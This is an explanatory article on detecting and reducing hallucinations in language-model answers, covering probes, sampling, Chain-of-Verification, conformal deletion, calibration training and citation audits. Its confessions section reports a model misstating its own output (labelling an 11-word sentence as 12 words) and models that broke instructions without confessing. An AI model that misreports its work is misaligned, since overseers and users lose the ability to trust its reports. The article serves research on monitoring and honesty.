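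Even a good entity detector will miss some errors. If a biography said that Curie shared the 1903 prize with Albert Einstein, every name and date would be real, and only the relation between them would be false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, although their labels sometimes covered a whole phrase when no single entity was wrong. The labels were also imperfect. The labelling process found 80.6% of the errors that the researchers planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

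Attaching a probe to a model requires access to its hidden states, which for most commercial chatbots only the developer has. An outsider could instead feed the chatbot's text through an open model that has its own probe. Among the five open models in the study, checking another model's text this way typically changed the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, so they might do worse still on text from the leading commercial ones.

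*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network, on the grounds that a linear probe misses more complex patterns in the hidden states. It reports that this improves detection.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Bouchard and colleagues estimated the overall accuracy of a biography fairly well by averaging the scores of its claims. For the best methods, this average correlated with the share of supported claims at 0.57 to 0.74, depending on the model. The average might help a reader choose the more accurate of two biographies, but finding the errors requires a separate score for each part.

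The software also has to match parts across the sampled answers, because two long answers to the same question rarely cover the same facts. Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways to do this. Claim-response methods, such as the formula in the section on sampling, check each claim against the full text of every sampled answer. Graph methods collect the claims from all the answers, link each claim to the answers that imply it, and give higher scores to claims near the centre of the network. Question methods turn each claim or sentence into questions and check whether the model answers them consistently, as semantic entropy does. The researchers also tried comparing each sentence with its closest match in every sampled answer.

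They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500 biographies and 400 questions about science and geography. In the table, each AUROC range covers the five models, using the best method of each type. The last column shows how many extra texts language models have to generate for an answer of 25 claims in five sentences, calculated with the paper's formulas and the study's sample sizes.

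| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim against full answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph of claims | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | about 31 |
| Questions about claims | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Sentence against full answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
| Sentence against closest match | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
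| Questions about sentences | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 | 65 |

Comparing claims with full answers was always the best method or within 0.01 of it, and it took about a third of the computation of the graph methods. Sampling more than five answers barely improved the results, so the method needs only six calls instead of 11. Scoring whole sentences instead of claims worked less well, probably because many sentences mix true and false claims. Depending on the model and questions, the reference articles supported 65% to 79% of claims but only 35% to 58% of sentences.

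Questions about single claims gave the worst results, though they needed the most calls. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model could correctly give a different answer each time, and the method would treat the variation as doubt. Farquhar and colleagues got better results by splitting biographies into larger pieces.

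Bouchard and colleagues then deleted the claims with the lowest scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, deleting the lower-scoring half raised the share of supported claims from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, the number of supported claims fell from 72 to about 45, so the deletion removed about 27 supported claims along with 23 unsupported ones.

The scores are better for ranking claims than for estimating how likely each one is to be true. Few of the methods had a calibration error below 10 percentage points, and some of the graph methods had errors above 60. The study used FActScore's grading, which counts some true claims as errors.

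### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement between answers shows that a model's output is stable, not that it is true. If a model has wrongly learned that Curie won her chemistry prize in 1912, it may give that year in all five samples. The semantic entropy is then 0, the claim-response score is close to 1, and the false claim appears to be one of the most reliable in the biography. A hundred samples wouldn't help, because they would only show that the model nearly always gives that answer.

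Farquhar and colleagues restrict their method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They expect the method to miss misconceptions learned from training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning. Their published AUROC already reflects these misses because they tested the method on all kinds of wrong answers.

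Partial agreement causes the same problem. For example, three of Llama 3.3's five biographies called Rory Byrne an architect. A false claim that appears in three versions can score higher than a true claim that appears in only one.

Token probabilities and stated confidence can also be high for a well-learned falsehood. A probe might do better, because its training labels come from the web rather than from the model's agreement with itself. But it can only succeed if the model's hidden states differ between learned falsehoods and learned facts. Obeso and colleagues don't report separate results for errors that a model repeats.

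### What tests of detectors measure

An AUROC for long answers can reflect a detector's ability to tell easy subjects from hard ones as well as its ability to tell true claims from false ones within an answer. Suppose a biography of a famous person has nine true claims and one false one, and the detector scores them all 0.9. A biography of an obscure person has one true claim and nine false ones, all scored 0.5. Within each biography the scores are identical, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the twenty claims gives an AUROC of 0.90, because the first biography has the higher scores and most of the true claims. Obeso and colleagues and Bouchard and colleagues report a single AUROC for each model and question set, so some of their detectors' success could come from telling easy subjects from hard ones.

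Amit and colleagues measured both versions with the SALT benchmark. Its main results cover six tasks with one exact answer each, such as multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output or converting a DNA sequence to its complement, so a program can mark every part without a human or AI judge. Within a single answer, many models scored only 0.45 to 0.7 on the smallest units, such as one number in a matrix. Pooled scores were significantly better for whole lines than for the smallest units.

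SALT also compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason before answering, and tried prompting the ordinary ones to reason step by step. Reasoning raised precision by 78.2% in relative terms but lowered AUROC by 23.3%, so the models made fewer mistakes, but their confidence was less useful for finding those that remained. The benchmark's tasks can be marked exactly but are less realistic, since a wrong matrix entry may not resemble an invented date. The study tested only token probabilities and stated confidence, so the results don't show how well sampling or probes would work within a single answer.

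Each DNA letter has a fixed complement, so Amit and colleagues could corrupt earlier parts of an answer without changing what should come next. These errors made the model more likely to get later letters wrong. In this task, at least, early mistakes caused later ones, unlike in the experiment that altered the first sentence of a biography.

A detector can also score well by using the wrong part of the text. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that are supposed to assess a model's written reasoning by changing the texts in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged, while REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. A detector that really assesses the reasoning should still identify the texts that originally led to wrong answers.

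Several detectors could not reliably tell good reasoning from bad under the FORCE and REMOVE conditions. One version of semantic entropy compares final answers, which FORCE makes identical, so its AUROC on competition mathematics was exactly 0.50, or chance, with all five models. RACE, which was designed to judge reasoning, scored 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE on one set of puzzles. With the same model on a set of science questions, it scored 0.59 under REMOVE but 0.24 under FORCE, where it usually ranked bad reasoning above good.

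Zollicoffer and colleagues propose their own detector, TRACT, which uses surface features such as hedging, the length of each step and shared vocabulary. Its scores barely changed between the two conditions, largely because it is designed to ignore the steps that state the answer. A detector that relies on the final answer can still help someone who only wants to know whether that answer is right, but it is much less useful for finding the faulty step. All four benchmarks had fixed answers, so the study doesn't show whether detectors rely on similar shortcuts with biographies or reports.

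The labels used to score detectors can also be wrong. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for 900 short answers to trivia and general-knowledge questions and compared them with automatic labels. Automatic labels usually depend on a short reference answer. If the reference is "1911" and a model replies "1911, for discovering radium and polonium", a strict labeller may call the reply a hallucination because the reference doesn't mention the elements, even though the extra detail is true.

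When GPT-5.4 was told to judge 300 answers by whether the reference supported them, it rejected 144 of the 147 that the human annotator had accepted. When it was told instead to look for contradictions and false details, it rejected only 40 of those 147, but the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 0 to 17. With the same change in instructions, the number of answers Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected fell only from 28 to 24.

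Such labels could give a detector credit for flagging answers that add detail, whether or not the detail is true. Valjakka and colleagues class the labels for several well-known detectors as reference-based, including those for the short answers in the semantic entropy study. People labelled that study's biography claims by hand, so the criticism doesn't apply to those labels. The problem could be worse in longer answers because they contain more extra detail, but Valjakka and colleagues didn't test any.

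### How many flags are right

Even with accurate labels, AUROC doesn't show how many of a detector's flags a reader could trust. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, two of them false, and a detector catches 80% of errors while wrongly flagging 10% of true claims. The average number of flags is

0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 38 = 1.6 + 3.8 = 5.4,

of which 1.6, or about 30%, are right. Most of the flags are false alarms because the answer contains 19 times as many true claims as false ones.

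These flags would still be useful for deciding what to look up. On average, checking the 5.4 flagged claims finds 80% of the errors, while checking the same number at random finds about 14%. An unflagged claim has about a 1% chance of being false, compared with 5% for any claim before flagging. But someone who disbelieved every flagged claim without checking would be wrong about 70% of them.

The 80% in this example is optimistic. At the same rate of false alarms, the best probe in the table above caught 72% of false entities. If it did equally well on claims, about 28% of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable to use in products.

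The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often the model is wrong. The next table shows this share for the example detector on 40-claim answers with different error rates. The lowest error rate is the one reported for the thinking version of GPT-5.2 on everyday prompts.

| Claims that are false | Average number of flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
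| 30% | 12.4 | 9.6 | 77% |
| 5% | 5.4 | 1.6 | 30% |
| 0.8% | 4.2 | 0.3 | 6% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in all three rows because it compares one true claim with one false claim, regardless of how rare false claims are. A detector that works well on an error-prone model may therefore produce mostly false alarms on a more accurate one. For half the flags to be right while the detector still catches 80% of errors, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4% in the middle row and 0.6% in the bottom row.

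## How models check and revise their own answers

When most of a detector's flags are false alarms, deleting every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones. Software can instead check the flagged claims and revise the answer before anyone reads it. The check can use search results or the model that wrote the draft.

### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model check its own drafts without any outside source. They illustrated the method's four steps with a request to name politicians born in New York City.

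1. The model drafts an answer. The draft names Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions. It now gives Clinton's birthplace as Chicago, Trump's as Queens and Bloomberg's as Boston.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers. The new list starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

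The same model produced both the wrong list and the facts that contradict it. On questions like this one, only about 17% of the names listed by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, were right. When the researchers asked it about each name individually, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

The third step works best when the prompt doesn't include the draft. A language model tends to continue in line with the text in its prompt, so if the draft says Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to repeat that mistake when checking. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions on biographies. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. The last version adds a prompt for each question that compares the answer with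 the draft.

| Version | Claims supported | Claims per biography |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft, no checking | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added about three percentage points, and the explicit comparison added nearly eight more. Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of the full method's effect. An average biography went from about 9.3 supported claims and 7.3 unsupported ones to 8.8 and 3.5, so the revision removed about half of the unsupported claims and few of the supported ones. Lists of names lost a larger share of their correct answers. In the most precise version, wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

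Open questions worked better than yes/no questions in the factored version. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question, whether or not it was true.

The comparison step can also raise false alarms. Dhuliawala and colleagues give an example in which a draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The model then generates a question about when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836. They treat this as an inconsistency that the comparison should catch, but both dates are right because Texas was an independent republic in between.

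### Errors a model can't find by itself

Chain-of-Verification helps when a model has learned a fact but gets it wrong in the draft, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Llama 3.3's separate answers about Rory Byrne's profession were as wrong as its biography, so a revision based on them could have replaced one wrong profession with another. An error that the model repeats every time will also pass the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this objection for engineering, where answers often depend on detailed and recently updated information.

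In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Not everyone accepts this as a general rule, and a 2024 paper is titled *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*.

Researchers may disagree partly because they count different things as self-correction. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, separates experiments in which a model has only its own feedback from those that supply search results, a program that runs code, or even the correct answer. It also considers whether the first answer was the best the model could have given. A careless first prompt leaves easy mistakes for the revision to fix, and a better prompt might have produced the same improvement.

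Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own abilities limit their method, and they suggest adding search to its third step. Perplexity's search-based system still did better than their method on the rarest facts.

### Checking a draft against search results

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches only when it seems necessary. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers from memory, splits the answer into claims and rates its confidence in them. If the rating reaches a threshold, such as 70, and the answer meets the conditions in the question, the system returns the answer without searching.

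Otherwise, the software identifies the subject and first searches specialised sources such as medical or legal databases. It discards irrelevant pages, writes a new answer from the rest, and checks each claim in that answer against those pages. If the claims fail the check, it searches the open web. If they fail again, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

The researchers tested the system on 650 questions from five benchmarks. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the system's answers with answers written from memory alone. It preferred the system's answers in 83.7% of cases on questions about who held a post at a given time, and in 78.0% on questions about global statistics. These percentages show how often Gemma judged the system's answers to be better, not how often they were correct. Most of the questions called for short answers, so the results may not apply to a long report.

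Skipping the search saves money but depends on the model's confidence being justified, because a false claim that the model rates at 90 never reaches the search stage. Haque and colleagues also found that the system often answered questions with false premises as if the premises were true. Searching can make this worse, because pages on a related subject may supply material for an answer about something that doesn't exist. Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question has an answer before searching.

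Google offered a simpler check to the public in its Gemini chatbot. The user could press a button to have Google Search look for material about statements in a finished answer. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of design examples, records the messages that Gemini displayed during the check, including "Evaluating Gemini's statements" and "Check completed". According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, as it stood in March 2026, the colours had these meanings:

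| Highlight | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Green | Search found content likely to be similar to the statement |
| Orange | Search found content likely to be different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to judge, or the statement wasn't meant as fact |

These highlights help readers find claims to check, but they are weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Orange could mean that a source contradicted the claim or only that Google found no source, as with the "unsupported" label in research on error rates. Green meant that Google had found similar content, and a sentence with the right event but the wrong year can be very similar to a correct one. A claim without a highlight hadn't necessarily passed the check. The feature also skipped code and some tables, and the green link didn't necessarily lead to a page that Gemini had used to write the answer.

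In 2024, Google put Gemini's double-check button directly below each response and promoted the feature as "Built-in fact checking". By March 2026 the button was in a "More" menu. In October 2026, the help page had a shorter title, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, and covered links to sources without mentioning double-checking. Google seems to have withdrawn the feature, apparently without announcing it publicly.

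### One sentence rewritten four ways

After finding a doubtful claim, a system has to decide what to do with it. For example, only the year is wrong in the sentence "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, for chemistry, came in 1912".

| Treatment | Revised sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Correct it | "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, for chemistry, came in 1911." |
| Delete the doubtful claim | "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was for chemistry." |
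| Make it less specific | "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, for chemistry, came in the early 1910s." |
| Hedge it | "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, for chemistry, came in about 1912, but I'm not sure of the year." |

A corrected sentence is the most useful, but writing one requires a reliable source or at least a better answer from the model. The system also has to find everything that depended on the error. If the next sentence says that Curie had waited nine years since her first prize in 1903, correcting the date of her second prize from 1912 to 1911 creates a contradiction.

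The other three treatments need only a sign that the year is doubtful. Deletion and vaguer wording remove the error but leave the reader unaware of the doubt. The hedged sentence keeps the wrong year but marks it as doubtful.

### Deleting claims with a guarantee

Deletion needs a cutoff, and an arbitrary one may leave too many errors or remove too much. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose it with conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling how often a system is wrong. The user sets an acceptable failure rate, *α*, and the method guarantees that

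P(every retained claim is correct) ≥ 1 − *α*.

With *α* at 0.2, at least 80% of the shortened answers should contain no errors, which is a much stronger guarantee than having 80% of the claims correct.

To set the cutoff, the researchers collect *n* answers and label every claim by hand. They give each claim a confidence score and find the lowest cutoff that would remove all the false claims from each answer. Then they put these *n* cutoffs in ascending order and use the one in position

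*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine labelled answers need cutoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With *α* at 0.2, *k* is 8, so the software deletes every claim scoring below 0.8 from future answers. The cutoff needed for a tenth answer is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in this order. In eight of them, a cutoff of 0.8 is high enough.

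This argument assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning the new question could have been any of the labelled ones. A cutoff set on biographies carries no guarantee for legal questions, or even for biographies of much more obscure people. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so answers could be right 95% of the time for famous people and 50% for obscure people while the overall rate stays at 80%.

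The number of labelled answers limits how strict the guarantee can be. The theorem requires *α* to be at least 1/(*n* + 1), so a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled answers. The result also depends on which answers happen to be in the labelled set. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 answers for each task and repeatedly split them in half, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it. The average result was very close to the target, but results for individual splits had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

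The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are useless, because the software can delete every claim, but good scores let it keep more of them. The most successful scoring method asked GPT-4 for five more answers and counted how often each claim reappeared. For biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. For questions taken from Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by roughly 15 percentage points. Mathematics answers improved by a similar amount when only about 10% of their claims were removed.

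The shortened biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. It dropped his date and place of birth and a claim that he had been nominated three times for a literary award. For the ambiguous name "John Estes", the first draft listed four people, and the revision kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Both revisions would seem natural to readers, but someone looking for another John Estes would not know that three others had been removed.

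### Making claims less specific

Goren and colleagues try to keep some of the information that deletion would lose. Their method, Selective Abstraction, first appeared in February 2026. For each claim with a low confidence score, the model writes a series of progressively vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all. It rates its confidence in each version, and the software keeps the most specific one above the threshold. A hypothetical series for the Curie claim might look like this:

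| Version | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| In 1912 | 55% |
| In the early 1910s | 88% |
| In the early twentieth century | 99% |
| No date | – |

With a threshold of 85%, the software would choose "in the early 1910s". The model then combines the selected claims into continuous text.

To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information a claim contains. They used the number of people or things it could describe. If *N* is the number of entities of the relevant type and *n* the number that fit the claim, then

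information = 1 − log *n* / log *N*.

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the birthplace keeps none. The formula measures only how far a claim narrows the possibilities, so a trivial detail could score higher than an important one.

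The researchers tested five models on FActScore biographies and LongFact questions. They plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information retained, then compared the areas under the curves. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. On the biographies, the area averaged 20.7% smaller with Selective Abstraction than with deletion across the five models. On LongFact, it averaged 13.2% smaller. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

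Much of Selective Abstraction's benefit may come simply from rewriting doubtful claims instead of deleting them. Its advantage shrank to 7.1% for biographies and 8.3% for LongFact when compared with a simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim without the ordered series. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, the simpler method was slightly better.

The tests also included Chain-of-Verification and several rounds of ordinary self-revision. The next table shows how many percentage points higher each method's error rate was than Selective Abstraction's at the same level of retained information. The figures are averages over the five models.

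| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-Verification | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| One revision of the whole answer | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Two revisions | 20.2 | 17.7 |
| Four revisions | 19.5 | 18.5 |

Asking for more revisions didn't close the gap. Some of the methods compared produced answers with more information than the originals, so the model was adding claims during a step meant to make the answer more reliable. Goren and colleagues designed both the winning method and the measure of information. Their automatic fact-checker, which uses Wikipedia, agreed fairly well with human labels, but independent tests would be more convincing.

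Like Mohri and Hashimoto, they give a procedure for choosing the threshold, but theirs controls the share of claims that are false rather than the share of answers that contain a false claim. This guarantee is weaker for long answers.

Vaguer wording works best when only a detail is wrong. Illingworth's summary said that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper it described never tested memory, so "poetry can improve memory" would have been just as wrong. The method also leaves a false claim unchanged if the model assigns it high confidence. Human and AI judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, but Goren and colleagues still recommend telling readers when a system has made claims less specific.

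### Training a model to hedge

A hedge keeps the detail and tells the reader how far to trust it. Goren and colleagues tried something similar by telling models to match the level of detail to their uncertainty while writing, but this had limited success. For biographies, the error rate was still about 12 points higher than with Selective Abstraction. Putting different confidence thresholds in the instructions didn't produce a useful range of answers from cautious to detailed.

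*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), by Band and colleagues, uses training instead. The method scores an answer by what readers can predict after reading it. A passage about Curie might lead readers to give 1912 a 60% chance of being the right year. The aim is for such forecasts to be calibrated. Collecting enough forecasts from people would be expensive, so the researchers used simulated readers during training and people for some of the final tests.

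A scoring rule for forecasts can reward honest hedging. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If a certain kind of claim is true 60% of the time, readers who are always completely sure it is true get an average score of 0.40, while readers who put the chance at 60% get 0.24. This rule is an illustration and may differ from the one used in training. Training a model on such scores rewards it for telling readers how unsure it is, which a test that counts only correct answers does not do.

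Band and colleagues report that readers' forecasts became better calibrated, with accuracy similar to or better than that of strong models trained for factual accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions. Without further training, the model also produced calibrated claims throughout biographies, but that test used simulated readers, so it is less direct evidence of what people would conclude from a long answer.

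A model can be calibrated and still have the same confidence in true claims as in false ones, so training it to express its doubt is most useful when its confidence already differs between the two.

### Confessions

A model can also report its doubts outside the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

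In training, OpenAI rewards the main answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style, and separately rewards the confession only for honesty. An admission in the confession never lowers the reward for the main answer. In one example, a user asks for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its first sentence "(12)", although it has 11 words, then reports in the confession that it failed to meet the requirement.

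In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, including those where nothing went wrong. The model would have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it had misbehaved in half of the tests, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

The tests covered several kinds of behaviour, including hallucination. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed cases occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. VentureBeat described the method as compelling models to report their hallucinations, which is too strong because a model can't report mistakes it doesn't recognise. Unrecognised mistakes are also the ones most likely to appear in an answer without a hedge.

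Confessions could still help with guesses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, could have reported that it guessed Kalai's birthday, breaking the instruction to answer only if it knew. But a model that has learned a false date can sincerely report that it followed every instruction. OpenAI's reward model scores how complete the report is and how accurately it assesses compliance, so a false date can go undetected unless that assessment includes independent fact-checking.

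OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The published summary doesn't give a separate result for false claims in long answers, so readers can't tell from the 4.4% figure how many of those claims a confession would reveal.

### Accuracy, information and cost

The main results use different measures, so the figures in this table don't form a ranking.

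| Method | Gain | Information lost | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-Verification, Llama 65B biographies | Supported claims: 56% to 71% | About a quarter of all claims, but few supported ones | Two model calls per question, plus planning and rewriting |
| Search and rewriting, Haque and colleagues | Judge preferred the answer in up to 84% of cases | The whole answer, if the search fails | Searches and a new answer, unless confidence is high |
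| Conformal deletion, GPT-4 biographies | Answers with no errors: about 25% to 80% | About half of the claims | Labelled answers in advance, then five more drafts and scoring |
| Selective Abstraction | 13% to 21% better trade-off than deletion | Adjustable | Splitting, scoring and rewriting claims |
| Linguistic calibration | Better calibrated forecasts by readers | No deletion step | Extra training |
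| Confessions | A report on the answer, with 4.4% missed cases | None | Extra training and a second output |

Chain-of-Verification can require a lot of computation on long answers. The version with an explicit comparison needs 2*n* + 3 model calls for *n* questions, including the draft. An answer with 25 claims and one question for each would take 53 calls. Many of these calls can run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Goren and colleagues found that Selective Abstraction took about as long as giving a model more time to reason, but reduced errors more.

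The right balance between accuracy and detail depends on the use. Someone who needs a drug dose can't use "a moderate amount", so a system should look up the figure or say that it couldn't confirm it. For background reading on Marie Curie, "the early 1910s" is often precise enough. A student writing a timeline needs the year, so a correction or a visible warning would be more useful.

### Why readers rarely see the checks

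Haque and colleagues observe that users are rarely told which parts of an answer a system has verified. Dhuliawala and colleagues had already noted that showing readers the verification questions and answers would make the model's decisions easier to understand. This information often exists by the time the answer is ready, so a lack of checking can't fully explain why users rarely see it.

Speed is one likely reason companies don't run searches to check every answer. In January 2026, Google added an "Answer now" button to Gemini that stops the model's reasoning and gets an immediate answer from a faster model (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). The button suggests that Google expects some users to find even the existing wait too long. A company that ran searches on every answer would also pay for them on casual questions where nobody cared about the details.

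Highlighting doubtful claims might make a more honest product seem less reliable, because if a model makes few errors, most highlights would fall on true claims. Gemini's orange highlight also needed an explanation, because it could mean either a contradiction or a failed search. Silent revision avoids both problems by giving the reader an answer without highlights. Companies rarely publish their reasons for such choices, so it is hard to say how much each consideration matters.

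Confessions would not automatically change what readers see, because a company could use them to find problems without showing the confessions to the person who asked the question. The model writes a confession after its answer, when a system message prompts it to, and OpenAI says confessions are mainly useful for monitoring and diagnosis.

Silent checking can also hide how much checking took place. The system built by Haque and colleagues may search two sets of sources for one answer and none for the next, depending on the model's confidence. Unless the interface shows this, readers can't tell whether a claim was checked against sources or accepted on the model's confidence alone.

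## What citations do and fail to do for the reader

Most checking is invisible to readers, but citations are a visible sign of it. A link after a sentence suggests that the claim came from the linked page and that readers can confirm it there. Often both are true, but a model can also write a sentence from memory and then add a link to a page that may not contain the claim.

### How a link ends up beside a claim

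A search assistant produces a cited answer in roughly four steps. It turns the question into searches, selects pages or passages from the results, writes an answer with that material in its prompt, and attaches links to sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) explains that some systems write the links along with the text, while others look for matching sources afterwards. The first method can put the wrong link after a sentence, and the second can pick a page that resembles the sentence without supporting it.

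Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, add more steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source systems. In each system, one model condenses the search results, another writes notes from them, and an orchestrator model assembles the report. A claim can lose its source whenever one model passes text to the next. The paper distinguishes four types of error, illustrated here with a hypothetical report on Marie Curie.

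| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The notes mention her second Nobel Prize, and the report adds "in 1912" |
| Reliance on uncited material | The notes give the year without a source, and the report repeats it |
| Missing citation | The notes give the year with a source, and the report drops the link |
| Incomplete citation | The year and the prize come from two pages, and the report links to one |

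In a system called AI-Q, the component that copied passages from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of cases, while the component that wrote notes from several sources made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences. Combining sources may not be the only reason for the higher rate, because a small model wrote the notes.

A sentence that cites a real source can also contain details from the model's memory. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's Deep Research cited a real paper on database queries but listed as an author "Kulkarni", who had written a different paper on the subject. In TrajectoryKit, the weakest of the three systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, the orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources, much as the models in HalluHard cited real sources for invented details.

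### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of claims that their links support. Citation precision is the share of links that support their claim. Suppose an answer makes four claims about Curie:

| Claim | Linked pages | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She was born in Warsaw | A | A supports it |
| She shared the 1903 physics prize with Henri Becquerel | A and B | Both support it |
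| She won the chemistry prize in 1912 | C | None, because C gives 1911 |
| She died in 1934 | None | None |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four links give support, so precision is 75%. The claim about her death lowers recall even though it is true, because recall measures only whether a reader can check an answer through its links.

Citation precision and recall can each mislead on their own. A system could get perfect precision by citing a source only for Curie's birthplace. It could raise recall by attaching dozens of pages to every claim, leaving the reader to find the one that supports it.

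*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used both measures to audit Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. People judged each system's answers to 1,450 questions. On average, links fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of links supported their sentence. One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, the same mistake as in Bard's demonstration. It linked to a NASA page about the first such planet the telescope had confirmed. The page was real and on the right subject, so a quick glance might not have exposed the error.

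Liu and colleagues found that answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate links. They suggest that some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the links accurate but left irrelevant text in the answers. The systems they tested are now more than three years old.

### What newer audits found

Two recent audits cover Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims from the resulting Overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026.

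Other audits cover research agents. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines the papers that agents cite in answers to unsolved biomedical questions. All of these audits relied mainly on AI judges.

| Audit | What the judge checked | Support found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Each claim against all the readable pages its Overview cited | 89.0% |
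| Agnoli and colleagues | Each cited statement against its cited pages | About 57% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each sentence against its link, for the 11 leading commercial models | 39% to 77%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Each claim against a cited paper that exists | 37.4% full, 46.7% partial |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Each sentence that needed a citation, in three agents' reports | 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% |

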